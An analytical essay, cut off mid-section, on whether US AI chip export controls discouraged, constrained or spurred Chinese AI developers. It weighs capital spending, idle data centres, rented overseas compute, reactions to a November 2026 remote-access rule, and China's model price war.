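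China took 70 per cent of new shipbuilding orders worldwide in 2024. Yet it aimed to supply 60 per cent of its high-tech ship equipment by 2020 and had reached only 30 per cent by 2022. Beijing also misses targets in other industries, so missed targets in the chip industry are not necessarily the result of export controls.

These figures weaken the assumption that import substitution needs a foreign ban, but they are too limited to show that the controls made no difference. They measure market shares rather than effort, and tractors are much easier to make than advanced chips. A proper test would compare state support and private investment in each industry before and after 2022.

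### Old plans and new buyers

Critics of the controls reasonably reply that a government can plan for decades to replace foreign chips while its companies keep buying them. They argue that it was the companies' behaviour that changed after October 2022.

Some of Allen's evidence supports them. In 2023 Chinese chip factories still hesitated to buy Chinese tools, because foreign tools worked far better. Only 5 per cent of the chips in Chinese cars were made in China, although many car chips are older types that Chinese factories can make. One American chip executive told him that Beijing hardly needed a policy against American chips, because Washington's actions were "plenty frightening" and made Chinese firms avoid American chips where they could.

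Triolo describes a similar change in CSIS's *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*. Chinese chip companies would all rather remain part of the global industry, but they fear that Washington means to cut them off from it, so they put more resources into technologies that it has restricted or might restrict next. The controls also left many more Chinese chip designers unable to use foreign factories. Those designers now depend on how fast domestic manufacturing improves, regardless of what they think of Beijing's plans.

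Jin and colleagues made a more systematic comparison by counting how often developers "forked" software projects related to large language models, which means making their own copy of the code to work on. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to compute. China's open-source policy had not suddenly changed then, so developers may have been reacting to US policy.

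But copying code takes almost no work, so a rise in forks is weak evidence of effort. Other events may also have affected the two groups differently. OpenAI released ChatGPT weeks after the October 2022 controls and did not offer it in China, which gave Chinese developers another reason to turn to open models.

The reply is also less convincing for some companies than for others. YMTC was replacing American suppliers well before October 2022, apparently because it had seen what happened to ZTE and Huawei. The controls may not have made the large internet companies much more willing to buy Chinese chips, since they were still seeking large numbers of Nvidia's H200s more than three years after the controls began. The companies most likely to have changed their minds after 2022 are the chip manufacturers and designers, which lost access to foreign tools and manufacturing they had preferred.

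## Which behaviours would show giving up, and which racing harder

Chinese companies seldom state how hard they are trying, but their chip purchases, model training and reported spending give some indication. The table shows what eight kinds of behaviour would look like under four readings: discouragement, escalation, constraint and "no response", which means that a firm does what it would have done without the AI chip export controls. Redirection has no column because it would appear as less effort in the rows about models and more in the row about domestic chips.

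| Behaviour | Discouragement | Escalation | Constraint | No response | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | Falls or grows slowly | Rises | Rises if chips get dearer, falls if they run out | Rises with the AI boom | Very little |
| Price paid per unit of compute | The ordinary price, or nothing | Well above the ordinary price | Well above the ordinary price | Whatever the market charges | Discouragement from escalation and constraint |
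| Use of available chips | Usable chips stand idle | Full use | Full use | Mostly full use | Discouragement from all the others |
| Size of training runs | Shrinks although the firm has chips | Grows as fast as chips allow | As large as chips allow | Grows with the industry | Discouragement, if we know how many chips the firm has |
| Spending on domestic chips | Little, mostly to serve existing customers | More than the firm needs now | Enough to fill the gap | Follows older industrial policy | Escalation from constraint, but weakly |
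| Hiring | Researchers leave and nobody replaces them | Grows, in models or chips | Steady | Follows the market | Little |
| Cancelled projects | No replacement | A larger replacement | A search for a substitute | A few, for ordinary reasons | Discouragement from constraint, once the firm's next step is clear |
| Delayed releases | The firm shelves or shrinks the model | A delay to build a bigger one | A delay until chips arrive | Ordinary slips | Very little |

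The rows on price and on the use of chips are the most helpful. A firm that pays high prices and queues for chips is constrained, since a discouraged firm would have no reason to pay a smuggler's mark-up. If a firm leaves affordable chips unused, it has given up, because a firm short of chips would have no reason to let any stand idle.

Unused chips can be a sign of giving up only if the firm is able and allowed to use them. ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 수출 규제에 中 빅테크, AI 개발 '해외 우회' 가속* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, but that Chinese regulators stopped it from using them in new data centres. If some of those chips ended up in storage, that would reflect the regulators' aims, not ByteDance's.

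The rule also doesn't distinguish constraint from escalation. Suppose one firm always wanted 10,000 chips, while the controls led another to want 20,000 instead of 10,000. If each can get only 5,000, both will queue, pay more and run every chip they have, even though the controls raised only the second firm's demand.

Cancelled projects are weak evidence that a firm is giving up until we know why it cancelled them and what it did next. In early 2025 Microsoft paused or dropped data centres in the United States, Britain, continental Europe and Indonesia, according to Capacity Media's *Microsoft hits pause on more data centre builds amid AI rethink*. Analysts at TD Cowen thought Microsoft had more capacity than it needed. Many observers would have taken the same cuts by Alibaba as a sign of discouragement, but Microsoft faced no ban on buying chips.

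Staffing is just as easy to misread. Justin (Junyang) Lin, the Qwen technical lead, put China's chance of leading at 20 per cent. Two months later he was stepping down, just before Alibaba moved its AI operations into a new unit, according to Modern Retail's *Alibaba’s vision for the agentic era comes into focus* (2026). Researchers leave companies for many reasons, so the timing doesn't show that the two events are connected. The number of researchers working on frontier models would be a useful measure, but companies seldom publish it.

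### How little a rise in spending tells

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rows differ. Suppose an observer gives each of the four readings a 25 per cent chance, then learns that a Chinese company's capital expenditure rose by half in a year. The chance of such a rise is 90 per cent under escalation and 80 per cent under an AI boom that would have happened anyway. It is 70 per cent for a constrained company, which would often spend more because it has to buy more expensive chips, and 50 per cent for a discouraged one, which might still spend more to serve its customers.

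The four starting probabilities are equal, so by Bayes' rule the new probability of discouragement is its likelihood divided by the sum of all four likelihoods, 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8), or 17 per cent.

Now suppose that the observer learns instead that the company left a large share of its usable, affordable chips idle for six months.

| | Discouragement | Escalation | Constraint | No response |
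|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Likelihood of a 50% rise in capital expenditure | 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Belief after the rise | 17% | 31% | 24% | 28% |
| Likelihood of idle chips | 40% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Belief after idle chips | 83% | 4% | 2% | 10% |

The rise in spending raises the probability of escalation only from 25 to 31 per cent, barely above that of no response. Idle chips raise the probability of discouragement from 25 to 83 per cent, and it is still 75 per cent if the observer sees both signs.

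Finding that a company uses all its chips is much weaker evidence than finding them idle, because even a discouraged company can usually put its chips to use. In the example it does so 60 per cent of the time, so full use lowers the probability of discouragement only from 25 to 17 per cent. The strength of the evidence from idle chips also depends on how often chips stand idle for ordinary reasons. If that happened 20 per cent of the time when there was no response to the controls, rather than 5 per cent, finding idle chips would raise the probability of discouragement to 63 per cent.

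### What Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance did

Alibaba and Tencent publish their capital expenditure every quarter. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is a private company and does not.

| Quarter ending | Alibaba, billion yuan | Tencent, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | – | about 17 |
| June 2025 | about 39 | – |
| September 2025 | about 32 | 13.0 |
| March 2026 | – | 31.9 |
| June 2026 | about 68 | 52.8 |
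| September 2026 | 50.5 | 81.4 |

Tencent's 2026 figures come from The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. The 2024 figure is calculated from the 24 per cent fall that Tencent (2025) reported a year later. Alibaba's approximate figures are its cash from operations minus its free cash flow, using the results announcements for each period (Alibaba, 2026). For the latest quarter, this gives 50.2 billion yuan, close to the 50.5 billion the company reported.

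These numbers start two years after the first controls, so they cannot show whether the trend changed in October 2022. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan in the September 2026 quarter, which was 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*, but about a quarter less than in the previous three months. An observer could read this as a surge or a retreat depending on the comparison, and the timing of deliveries may explain much of the difference.

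A fall in capital expenditure can wrongly suggest that a company is losing interest in AI. Tencent's capital expenditure fell 24 per cent in the autumn of 2025. The company said at the time that a chip shortage was holding back its cloud business because it was keeping its AI chips for its own use, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. A year later, Tencent's capital expenditure was more than six times as high.

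That figure leaves out a large part of what Tencent paid for compute. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that Tencent's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the September 2026 quarter and would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for compute. Those payments came to 86 billion yuan. Tencent counted them in its operating cash flow, so capital expenditure totals probably exclude them.

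Higher prices explain some of the increase. Tencent's managers said equipment was relatively expensive and they expected it to be much cheaper by 2028, according to ITHome's *腾讯：更多企业转向国产芯片，将助推国内供应链建设提速* (2026). If everything the two companies bought had tripled in price over the year, as servers with eight H200s did on the mainland market, Tencent would still have bought about twice as much equipment as a year earlier, but Alibaba would have bought only about half as much. Most equipment prices surely rose by far less, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

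Alibaba's managers attributed their spending mainly to demand. In November 2025, Alibaba (2025) reported capital expenditure of about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over four quarters. Sun (2025) quotes the chief executive, Eddie Wu, as saying that the company's three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan "might be on the small side". The plan averages about 32 billion yuan a quarter, and Alibaba has since spent well above that.

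Wu also described behaviour that closely fits constraint. ServerNews reports him saying that Alibaba could not install servers fast enough and was rationing them, giving priority to customers who used its full range of cloud services. Even its three- to five-year-old chips were running at full capacity. StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2025) records that he expected AI resources to remain scarce for two or three years. Caixin Global's *Alibaba scales back retail spending, dismisses AI bubble fears* (2025) reports that Alibaba was cutting its spending on instant retail at the same time. A chief executive has reason to tell investors that demand exceeds supply, but Alibaba is unlikely to have turned away paying customers just to give that impression.

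The evidence for ByteDance has to come from what it bought and rented. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in January 2025, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. It later tried to buy the H200 and then the weaker RTX Pro 5500, and both ByteDance and Alibaba trained models in South-East Asia. None of the three companies looked discouraged before November 2026. All were short of chips, but we can't tell whether the controls also made them want more chips.

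### Data centres that stood idle

Reports of unused chips are the main evidence against this picture. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation into China's new AI data centres. Local governments, state-owned companies and private investors rushed to build them after ChatGPT appeared. Investors proposed more than 500 projects in 2023, and at least 150 were operating by late 2024. Many then stood largely empty. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from 180,000 yuan to 75,000 yuan, or about $1.70 per chip per hour.

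Most owners of the idle chips were never in the AI race, even though idle chips at falling prices meet the rule's criterion. Some had built data centres to obtain cheap land, subsidised green energy or loans, and a few resold electricity meant for AI at a profit. Others had relied on middlemen who exaggerated demand. Their centres would probably have stood idle whether or not Chinese developers had become discouraged, so in the Bayesian example their idleness would have about the same likelihood under all four readings and would barely change the starting beliefs.

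The fall in server rents is harder to dismiss as a sign of discouragement, because developers desperate for compute should have rented such cheap servers. Tom's Hardware attributes the fall to a shift in demand from training to inference, which needs fast responses to users more than huge clusters in remote provinces. A developer that needs thousands of linked chips in one place also gains little from a few hundred in each of many places. Still, some smaller developers may have stopped training their own models, as 01.AI did. That is the closest this evidence comes to showing discouragement, although competition from a Chinese rival's cheap models could explain it as well as American controls could.

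The spare capacity did not last, at least at the large companies. By the end of 2025 Alibaba had no idle chips, and by the autumn of 2026 buyers were paying three times the previous year's price for H200 servers. An observer relying on reports from early 2025 would now wrongly conclude that chips were still in surplus.

### How much computing power China rents abroad

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a useful test because it restricted access to data centres abroad, which Chinese developers relied on heavily. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research told The Straits Times that such data centres supplied roughly 30 per cent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms, while the Institute for Progress estimated 24 per cent.

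China's total computing power is uncertain too. Two researchers at ChinaTalk estimated it separately. One added up chip shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and foreign cloud access and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100 chips). The other started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and got 2.8 million, but warned in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

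If the total is 2.7 million H100-equivalents, shares of 24 and 30 per cent would mean that about 650,000 and 810,000 are rented abroad. The Institute for Progress projected a higher figure, about a million by the end of 2026, perhaps partly because its date is later. The first ChinaTalk researcher complained in the supply-side estimate that the US government can't see how much compute cloud companies provide to Chinese customers.

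Smuggling estimates vary even more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute. Even the lowest figure implies that many buyers thought banned chips were worth the legal risk and the middlemen's fees.

The Institute for Progress also projected that rented compute would nearly triple in 2027, to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The projection predates the rule, so it gives a rough idea of what Chinese firms might have done without it. If the projection was roughly right, Chinese developers were expanding quickly when Washington intervened, and a drop in rented compute in 2027 would be weak evidence that they had become less ambitious.

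### The first reactions to the November rule

Lenders and suppliers were the first to pull back. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*. Some privately called the loan dead. The bankers feared breaking the new rule, and there is no sign that ByteDance wanted fewer chips. Aolani said it was trying to go ahead legally.

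Lenders also held back on other loans. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* reports that some lenders delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, which serves ByteDance. One bank declined a $372 million loan for a centre used by Alibaba, and at least one fund stayed out of a $300 million loan for chips that Tencent would use in Thailand. These loans and Aolani's total about $7.8 billion. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings expected lenders to remain cautious even if Washington reversed the rule the next day.

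Some suppliers went further than the rule required. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Nvidia's distributors told customers that they would not sell to anyone renting compute to Chinese businesses, whatever the amount. If Chinese firms now rent less than the rule allows without a licence, it may be because they can't find anyone willing to serve them.

Moonshot itself walked away from a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). It had agreed to pay about 50 per cent in advance, or roughly $75 million, instead of the usual 15 per cent, or $22.5 million. The Jakarta Post takes this as a sign of how badly Moonshot wanted the chips. The landlord may also have demanded the larger payment because Moonshot is a young company, or because it feared that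 new American rules would end the deal early.

Moonshot was probably not discouraged, because it then searched harder for compute in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. A person with knowledge of its operations said compute available in China could not make up the shortfall. If Moonshot lost all access to compute abroad, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027.

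Zhipu's delay in releasing GLM-5.5 cannot by itself measure the rule's effect, because the delay has more than one cause. According to one of Reuters' sources, the model was already late when the rule took effect, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. Even if GLM-5.5 comes out in March 2027, an observer would have to work out how many months were lost to a lack of chips and how many to a lack of training data.

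Zhipu has not obviously lowered its aims either. It reportedly still intends to finish GLM-5.5, which is to have roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4. The company released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, giving customers something new while the larger model is unfinished. That release is weaker evidence, because a company that had given up on the larger model might also release a smaller one.

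Since mid-November, DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot to free compute for training, for instance by limiting the length of documents it will read, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. A discouraged developer would be more likely to keep its users happy and put off its next model. DeepSeek has also been training its next model, V5, on Huawei's chips.

But DeepSeek might have restricted its chatbot that month even without the new rule. It has trained its models in China, largely on Nvidia chips bought before the controls tightened, so it depended less on data centres abroad than Moonshot did. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba also told the newspaper that compute shortages had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year.

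Tencent expected the rule to affect its models but not its cloud revenue. Its cloud business mostly runs finished models, and James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said it could do this on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned that the next model would probably take longer. The Business Times reports that Tencent had been devoting more of its compute to serving models and renting out chips. Chips good enough to run models may be of little use for training them, so this shift may not mean that Tencent was choosing customers over research.

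Tencent also expects its capital expenditure to stay near the current peak through 2027 and fall gradually from 2028, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. Its managers expect equipment to be cheaper by then, so lower spending in 2028 need not mean less compute.

### One earnings call, three readings

Alibaba held its earnings call on 19 November 2026, the day the rule took effect. It had just reported capital expenditure of 50.5 billion yuan, up 60 per cent, but Wu said the company might lower its spending and its target for data-centre capacity, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*. Two months earlier, Alibaba had set that target at more than 20 gigawatts of electrical capacity worldwide by 2032. Wu also expected 2027 and 2028 to be the tightest years for compute in China, and said Alibaba would train its models in those years mainly on chips from its own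 design unit, T-Head.

The 60 per cent rise in spending cannot be a reaction to the remote-access rule, because the quarter ended on 30 September, though it could still be cited as evidence of escalation. Alibaba's move into chips could be cited too. The company sold $10 billion of shares in August to raise money for compute, and announced a new T-Head processor in September. It was already developing chips before the rule, but losing access to rented Nvidia chips gives it a stronger reason to use its own.

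The case for discouragement rests on Alibaba's 20-gigawatt target. Wu was talking about cuts, a year after he had thought his spending plan might be too small. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that Alibaba was moving past its period of heaviest investment in AI infrastructure. But the original target was extremely ambitious. TMTPost's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”* cites estimates that Alibaba's cloud business now has 4 to 6 gigawatts, so even a target of 15 gigawatts would mean growing to between 2.5 and almost four times its present size.

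If Alibaba were constrained, it would cut its plans because it could not get the chips to fill the buildings. This fits Wu's forecast of a shortage and his warning that the American rule would affect Alibaba's products in the coming year. Triolo says Alibaba and Moonshot depend more on Nvidia chips abroad than other Chinese developers do. A global target also depends on sites in countries where Alibaba's suppliers now need a licence to obtain advanced chips.

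Constraint, with some redirection towards domestic chips, best explains Alibaba's call. A company that expects a severe shortage and still considers spending less either cannot buy what it wants or no longer wants it. Alibaba said that it would buy more kinds of chip for inference, including from other Chinese makers, and that it was already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips. In September it had said that later Qwen models would grow to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters. That would be an obvious plan to drop if Alibaba had lost interest in the frontier, and there is no report that it has dropped it.

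Investor concern may explain part of the planned restraint. Alibaba's shares had fallen about 40 per cent that year amid concern about weak Chinese consumer demand and the cost of AI, and its free cash flow for the quarter was minus 34.5 billion yuan. Alibaba wants its free cash flow to turn positive again, and HK01 reports that it expects this in the second half of 2028. A company without chip problems might cut its spending for the same reason.

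Wu's confidence in T-Head also warrants some caution. He said that Chinese compute was developing faster than Alibaba had expected and T-Head's chips would fully support very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027. T-Head had confidentially applied to list in Hong Kong earlier that month, so Alibaba has good reason to praise T-Head's chips. If the chips fall short, Alibaba may have to train smaller models than it planned, which would look very much like discouragement from outside.

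### What two weeks cannot show

By early December 2026, most Chinese developers had probably not yet lost the compute they were renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 1 December guidance gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and the bureau will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The early reactions therefore show how companies behaved when they expected to lose chips. They may behave differently once they lose them, or they may get licences and keep the chips.

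The newest reports still concern suppliers more than Chinese developers. In early December Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reported that DayOne, a data-centre owner, was ending its contracts with a unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented compute to Chinese customers. The US government had put Megaspeed on the Entity List over allegations that it had diverted chips to China. The unit had rented 18 megawatts from DayOne. DayOne also needed to cut ties with Megaspeed before it could hope to revive its plans to list its shares.

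Discouragement would also take longer than two weeks to appear. Companies had already set their budgets for the quarter, and a developer halfway through a training run has good reason to finish it even if it doubts that it can win. Discouragement would show in how large the developer decides to make its next model. But it might never announce that decision, and might keep releasing models on schedule for months while it moved its researchers to other work.

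Executives' statements in the first days are also weak evidence. Tencent stressed that the rule affected the whole Chinese industry, which is probably true but also reassures shareholders who might otherwise blame Tencent's managers for a late model. Anonymous sources forecast delays at Zhipu and Moonshot, and the Moonshot forecast assumed a complete loss of foreign compute, which may not happen.

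The first two weeks also don't show whether Chinese chips can replace what developers lose. Huawei plans to make around 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, far fewer than customers want, according to the Hindustan Times. Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, although switching to Chinese chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

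## The price war and the weak economy as rival explanations

A price war over AI models and a weak economy in China could have produced much of the behaviour that observers attribute to the AI chip export controls. Developers have been fighting the price war since May 2024, and the economy has been weak since the property market turned down in 2021. Either can drive a company out of training large models, which looks like discouragement, or make companies spend more on AI, which looks like escalation.

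### How the price war began

Developers charge business customers by the token, which is often a short word or part of a longer one. On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan per million tokens read and 2 yuan per million written, while Baidu was charging 120 yuan for Wenxin 4.0. Most of DeepSeek's larger rivals cut their prices within about two weeks, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*.

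| Date in May 2024 | Company and model | Old price, yuan per million tokens | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek V2 | New model | 1 to read, 2 to write |
| 11 | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 | ByteDance Doubao | – | 0.8 |
| 21 | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 |
| 21 | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | – | Free |
| 21 | 01.AI Yi-Large | 20 | 20 (refused to join) |

In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said he had not expected a price war. He said DeepSeek had set its prices by working out its costs and adding a small profit. Zhipu had cut the price of only an entry-level product, he said, and ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's price with a flagship model. He thought the big companies had much higher costs and were selling at a loss to win users.

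They had a commercial reason to do so that did not depend on export controls. KrASIA describes the big companies' models as a "storefront" that brings in customers for their cloud services. Growth in China's corporate cloud market slowed from 15.9 per cent in the first half of 2023 to 9.5 per cent in the second half, according to Caixin Global (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and JD were already in a separate price war over cloud computing, and that deep discounts are common in China.

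### Whether the controls fed the price war

The controls may still have contributed by rewarding developers who could do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek's V2 used a new design for the part of the model that keeps track of earlier text, which ChinaTalk says needs 5 to 13 per cent as much memory as the usual design. Liang said he wanted stronger models from limited resources. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, told Fortune (2024) in May that "we squeeze everything we can from the compute available". *Alibaba shares slide after US$10.2 billion AI share sale*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that the lack of Nvidia chips pushed Chinese companies towards cheaper models and infrastructure.

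DeepSeek, which started the price war, was unusually well supplied with chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021, before the controls, according to Fortune (2025). If scarcity alone produced cheap models, we would expect the breakthrough to come from a developer with few chips. Meta and Microsoft, which faced no controls, also released smaller and cheaper models in April 2024.

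Efficiency also explains only DeepSeek's price. If Liang was right about ByteDance's and Alibaba's costs, those companies matched it with subsidies. A company short of chips would be unwise to cut a price by 97 per cent, because it would then have to serve all the new customers. The big cloud companies evidently thought they could. That fits the half-empty data centres of 2024 and suggests that a lack of chips for running models was not what limited them that year.

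The price war can produce what looks like escalation even if nobody is thinking about the United States. Suppose a developer cuts its price by three quarters and its customers use six times as many tokens. Its revenue rises by half, but it needs about six times as much computing power, so it has to buy many more servers. An outside observer would see capital expenditure jump.

Open releases can have the same cause. In August 2026 Alibaba made its flagship model, Qwen 3.8 Max, open-weight, the first time it had done so with its largest class of model. A Bloomberg report in Mint describes this as a return to putting user growth ahead of profit, and names Tencent and ByteDance as the rivals from which Alibaba hopes to win paying customers. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba had released more than 460 open models by then, which developers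 had downloaded over 3 billion times in six months. Competition for customers at home would be reason enough to release the models, though the downloads also help China's standing against American developers.

### Prices in 2026

Prices began to rise early in 2026. Zhipu raised the price of access to its models three times in two months, by 30, 20 and 10 per cent, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026). These increases compound to 72 per cent. The big cloud companies then raised their prices too, ending what one broker called a 20-year pattern of prices only falling. DeepSeek later cut its prices again, and prices have since moved in both directions.

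| 2026 | Rises | Cuts |
|---|---|---|
| February to April | Zhipu, three times; Alibaba Cloud by 5 to 34%; Baidu's cloud by 5 to 30%; Tencent Cloud by more than 430% for core models | – |
| May | – | DeepSeek V4 Pro by 75%; Xiaomi by up to 99% |
| June | ByteDance charges double for Doubao 2.1 | Tencent Cloud by up to 97.5% for DeepSeek's V4 models |
| August | DeepSeek V4 Pro by 350% for written tokens at peak hours | – |
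| September | – | DeepSeek, with its V4.1 Flash model |

Most of these figures come from The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) and Zhou (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*. Tencent Cloud appears in both columns within three months. Its supply of chips cannot have changed enough in that time to explain both moves, so a single price change is weak evidence of how short of chips a company is.

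DeepSeek's prices are the most revealing. In late June the company planned to double its rate at busy times, to $1.77 per million output tokens for V4 Pro (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). By mid-August the peak rate was $3.96, up from $0.87 (NDTV Profit, 2026, *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times*). In yuan, the price rose from 6 to 27 at peak hours and 13.5 at other times (Global Times, *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*). The 6 yuan price followed a 75 per cent cut, so the original must have been about 24 yuan. Three months after that "permanent" cut, customers using the model in working hours were therefore paying more than they had before it.

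DeepSeek did not change its prices to stem losses. Zhou cites a report that its gross margin on these sales was 82.9 per cent in the first seven months of the year, so running the models used about 17 yuan of every 100 it earned, before research and salaries. Liang says he aims to earn back the cost of equipment in ten months, and the equipment lasts about five years, which implies a similar margin. DeepSeek said that it changed its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". Charging half as much at night moves work to hours when chips would otherwise stand idle, as a company would want to do if it had more customers than computing power.

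It is harder to say whether the controls caused the shortage. Zhipu's chief executive reported that the company's prices rose 83 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 while the number of calls to its models rose more than fourfold. If the main change had been a loss of chips, use would have fallen as prices rose, so the main change must have been in demand. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, consume far more tokens than chatbots. One executive told The Business Times that an average exchange had grown from about 10,000 tokens to more than 50,000.

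The controls could still have made the price rise larger, because Chinese companies could not order as many Nvidia chips as they wanted to meet the new demand. But other equipment was scarce too. Some memory chips had more than doubled in price since the worldwide rush to build data centres in 2025, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu said that servers cost more than twice as much as in January 2025.

### Who stopped training large models

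01.AI is the clearest case of a Chinese developer that left the race to train the largest models. In mid-December 2024, it told its infrastructure team and its pre-training team that they would be reassigned. (Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model.) Alibaba, a major investor in 01.AI, made offers to the researchers, and the infrastructure team joined its cloud business. In an interview in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot* (2025), Lee said that 01.AI would not train anything larger than its existing Yi-Lightning model.

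Lee said the reason was financial. Only technology giants could afford to train the largest models, he said, and a start-up that spent its money on more chips to train them would not survive. 01.AI had revenue of just over 100 million yuan ($14 million) in 2024. Lee denied doubting that larger models would be better, but in the same interview he cited a warning that the gains from making models larger might have reached their limit. Wallstreetcn (2025) reports that he also named limits on chips and difficulty raising funds as problems for Chinese start-ups in general.

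Lee was worried about money before the price war. In March 2024 he told a conference that a "reckoning" was coming for AI companies that failed to turn a profit, according to Hetzner (2024). The price war then made it harder to profit. 01.AI kept its price at 20 yuan when Alibaba charged 0.5, and few customers will pay 40 times as much unless the model is far better.

In the lottery contest from earlier, a small cost disadvantage is enough to push out a weak firm. Suppose that nine equal developers, each with a cost of 1 per unit of effort, compete for a home market worth 100. Together they buy about 89 units, so a tenth developer's first unit has roughly a 1-in-89 chance of winning and is worth about 1.125. If its costs are 12.5 per cent higher than its rivals', it should stay out. Differences in size, skill or access to credit could easily raise a firm's costs by that much without any export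 controls.

The controls can also raise some developers' costs more than others'. If they raised all ten developers' costs equally, they would not push anyone out of this contest. But 01.AI rented all its chips, whereas DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had stocked up before the controls began. If scarcity raises rents, it hurts the developer that rents and helps the one with a stockpile. High-Flyer also had a hedge fund's profits to spend, so comparing the two companies cannot separate the effect of chips from the effect of money.

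01.AI probably was discouraged, in the sense that it could have trained another large model but decided that its chance of winning did not justify the cost. But its rivals in China discouraged it as much as those in California did. China did not necessarily lose the effort either, because the researchers could keep training large models at Alibaba. Lee even gave the foreign restrictions as a reason why China needed someone to keep training them.

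The evidence about Baichuan, another start-up, is much thinner. Its co-founder and former head of monetisation, Hong Tao, left in late 2024 for "personal reasons". The South China Morning Post mentioned the saturated market and the price war when it reported his departure, and noted that 01.AI had lost a senior executive in August. Because Hong had been in charge of making money, his departure is better evidence about Baichuan's sales than about its training plans.

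Exits can also mislead an observer who looks only at the companies that remain. In the earlier example, ten equal firms competing for a market worth 100 spent 9 each, or 90 in all. If five leave, the survivors spend 16 each, or 80 in all. Total effort has fallen by a ninth, but counting firms would exaggerate the decline, and looking only at the survivors' accounts would suggest a sharp rise. If the price war also halves the market's value, the survivors spend 8 each, or 40 in all. The effect of a price war on the country's effort therefore depends mostly on whether cheap tokens shrink or enlarge the market. The growth in use in 2026 suggests that they have helped to enlarge it.

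Many people in the industry expected a shake-out in any case. Liang said in 2024 that two or three of China's six other large-model start-ups might survive. In March 2025 Lee predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would dominate China while perhaps four developers led in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). He was too pessimistic about Zhipu and Moonshot, which were both still building larger models in late 2026. But Lee expected the number of American developers to shrink too, even though they can buy all the chips they can pay for, so a fall in the number of Chinese developers is not in itself a sign that the controls have worked.

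### How a weak economy reaches AI budgets

China's property slump affects AI mainly through household spending. Families whose homes have lost value tend to save more and shop less. Merchants then earn less and have less to pay in advertising fees and commissions to the online platforms, which fund much of China's AI. Falling prices also reduce the platforms' income. A platform that takes 3 per cent of each sale earns less when a shirt costs 80 yuan than when it cost 100, but server prices have risen.

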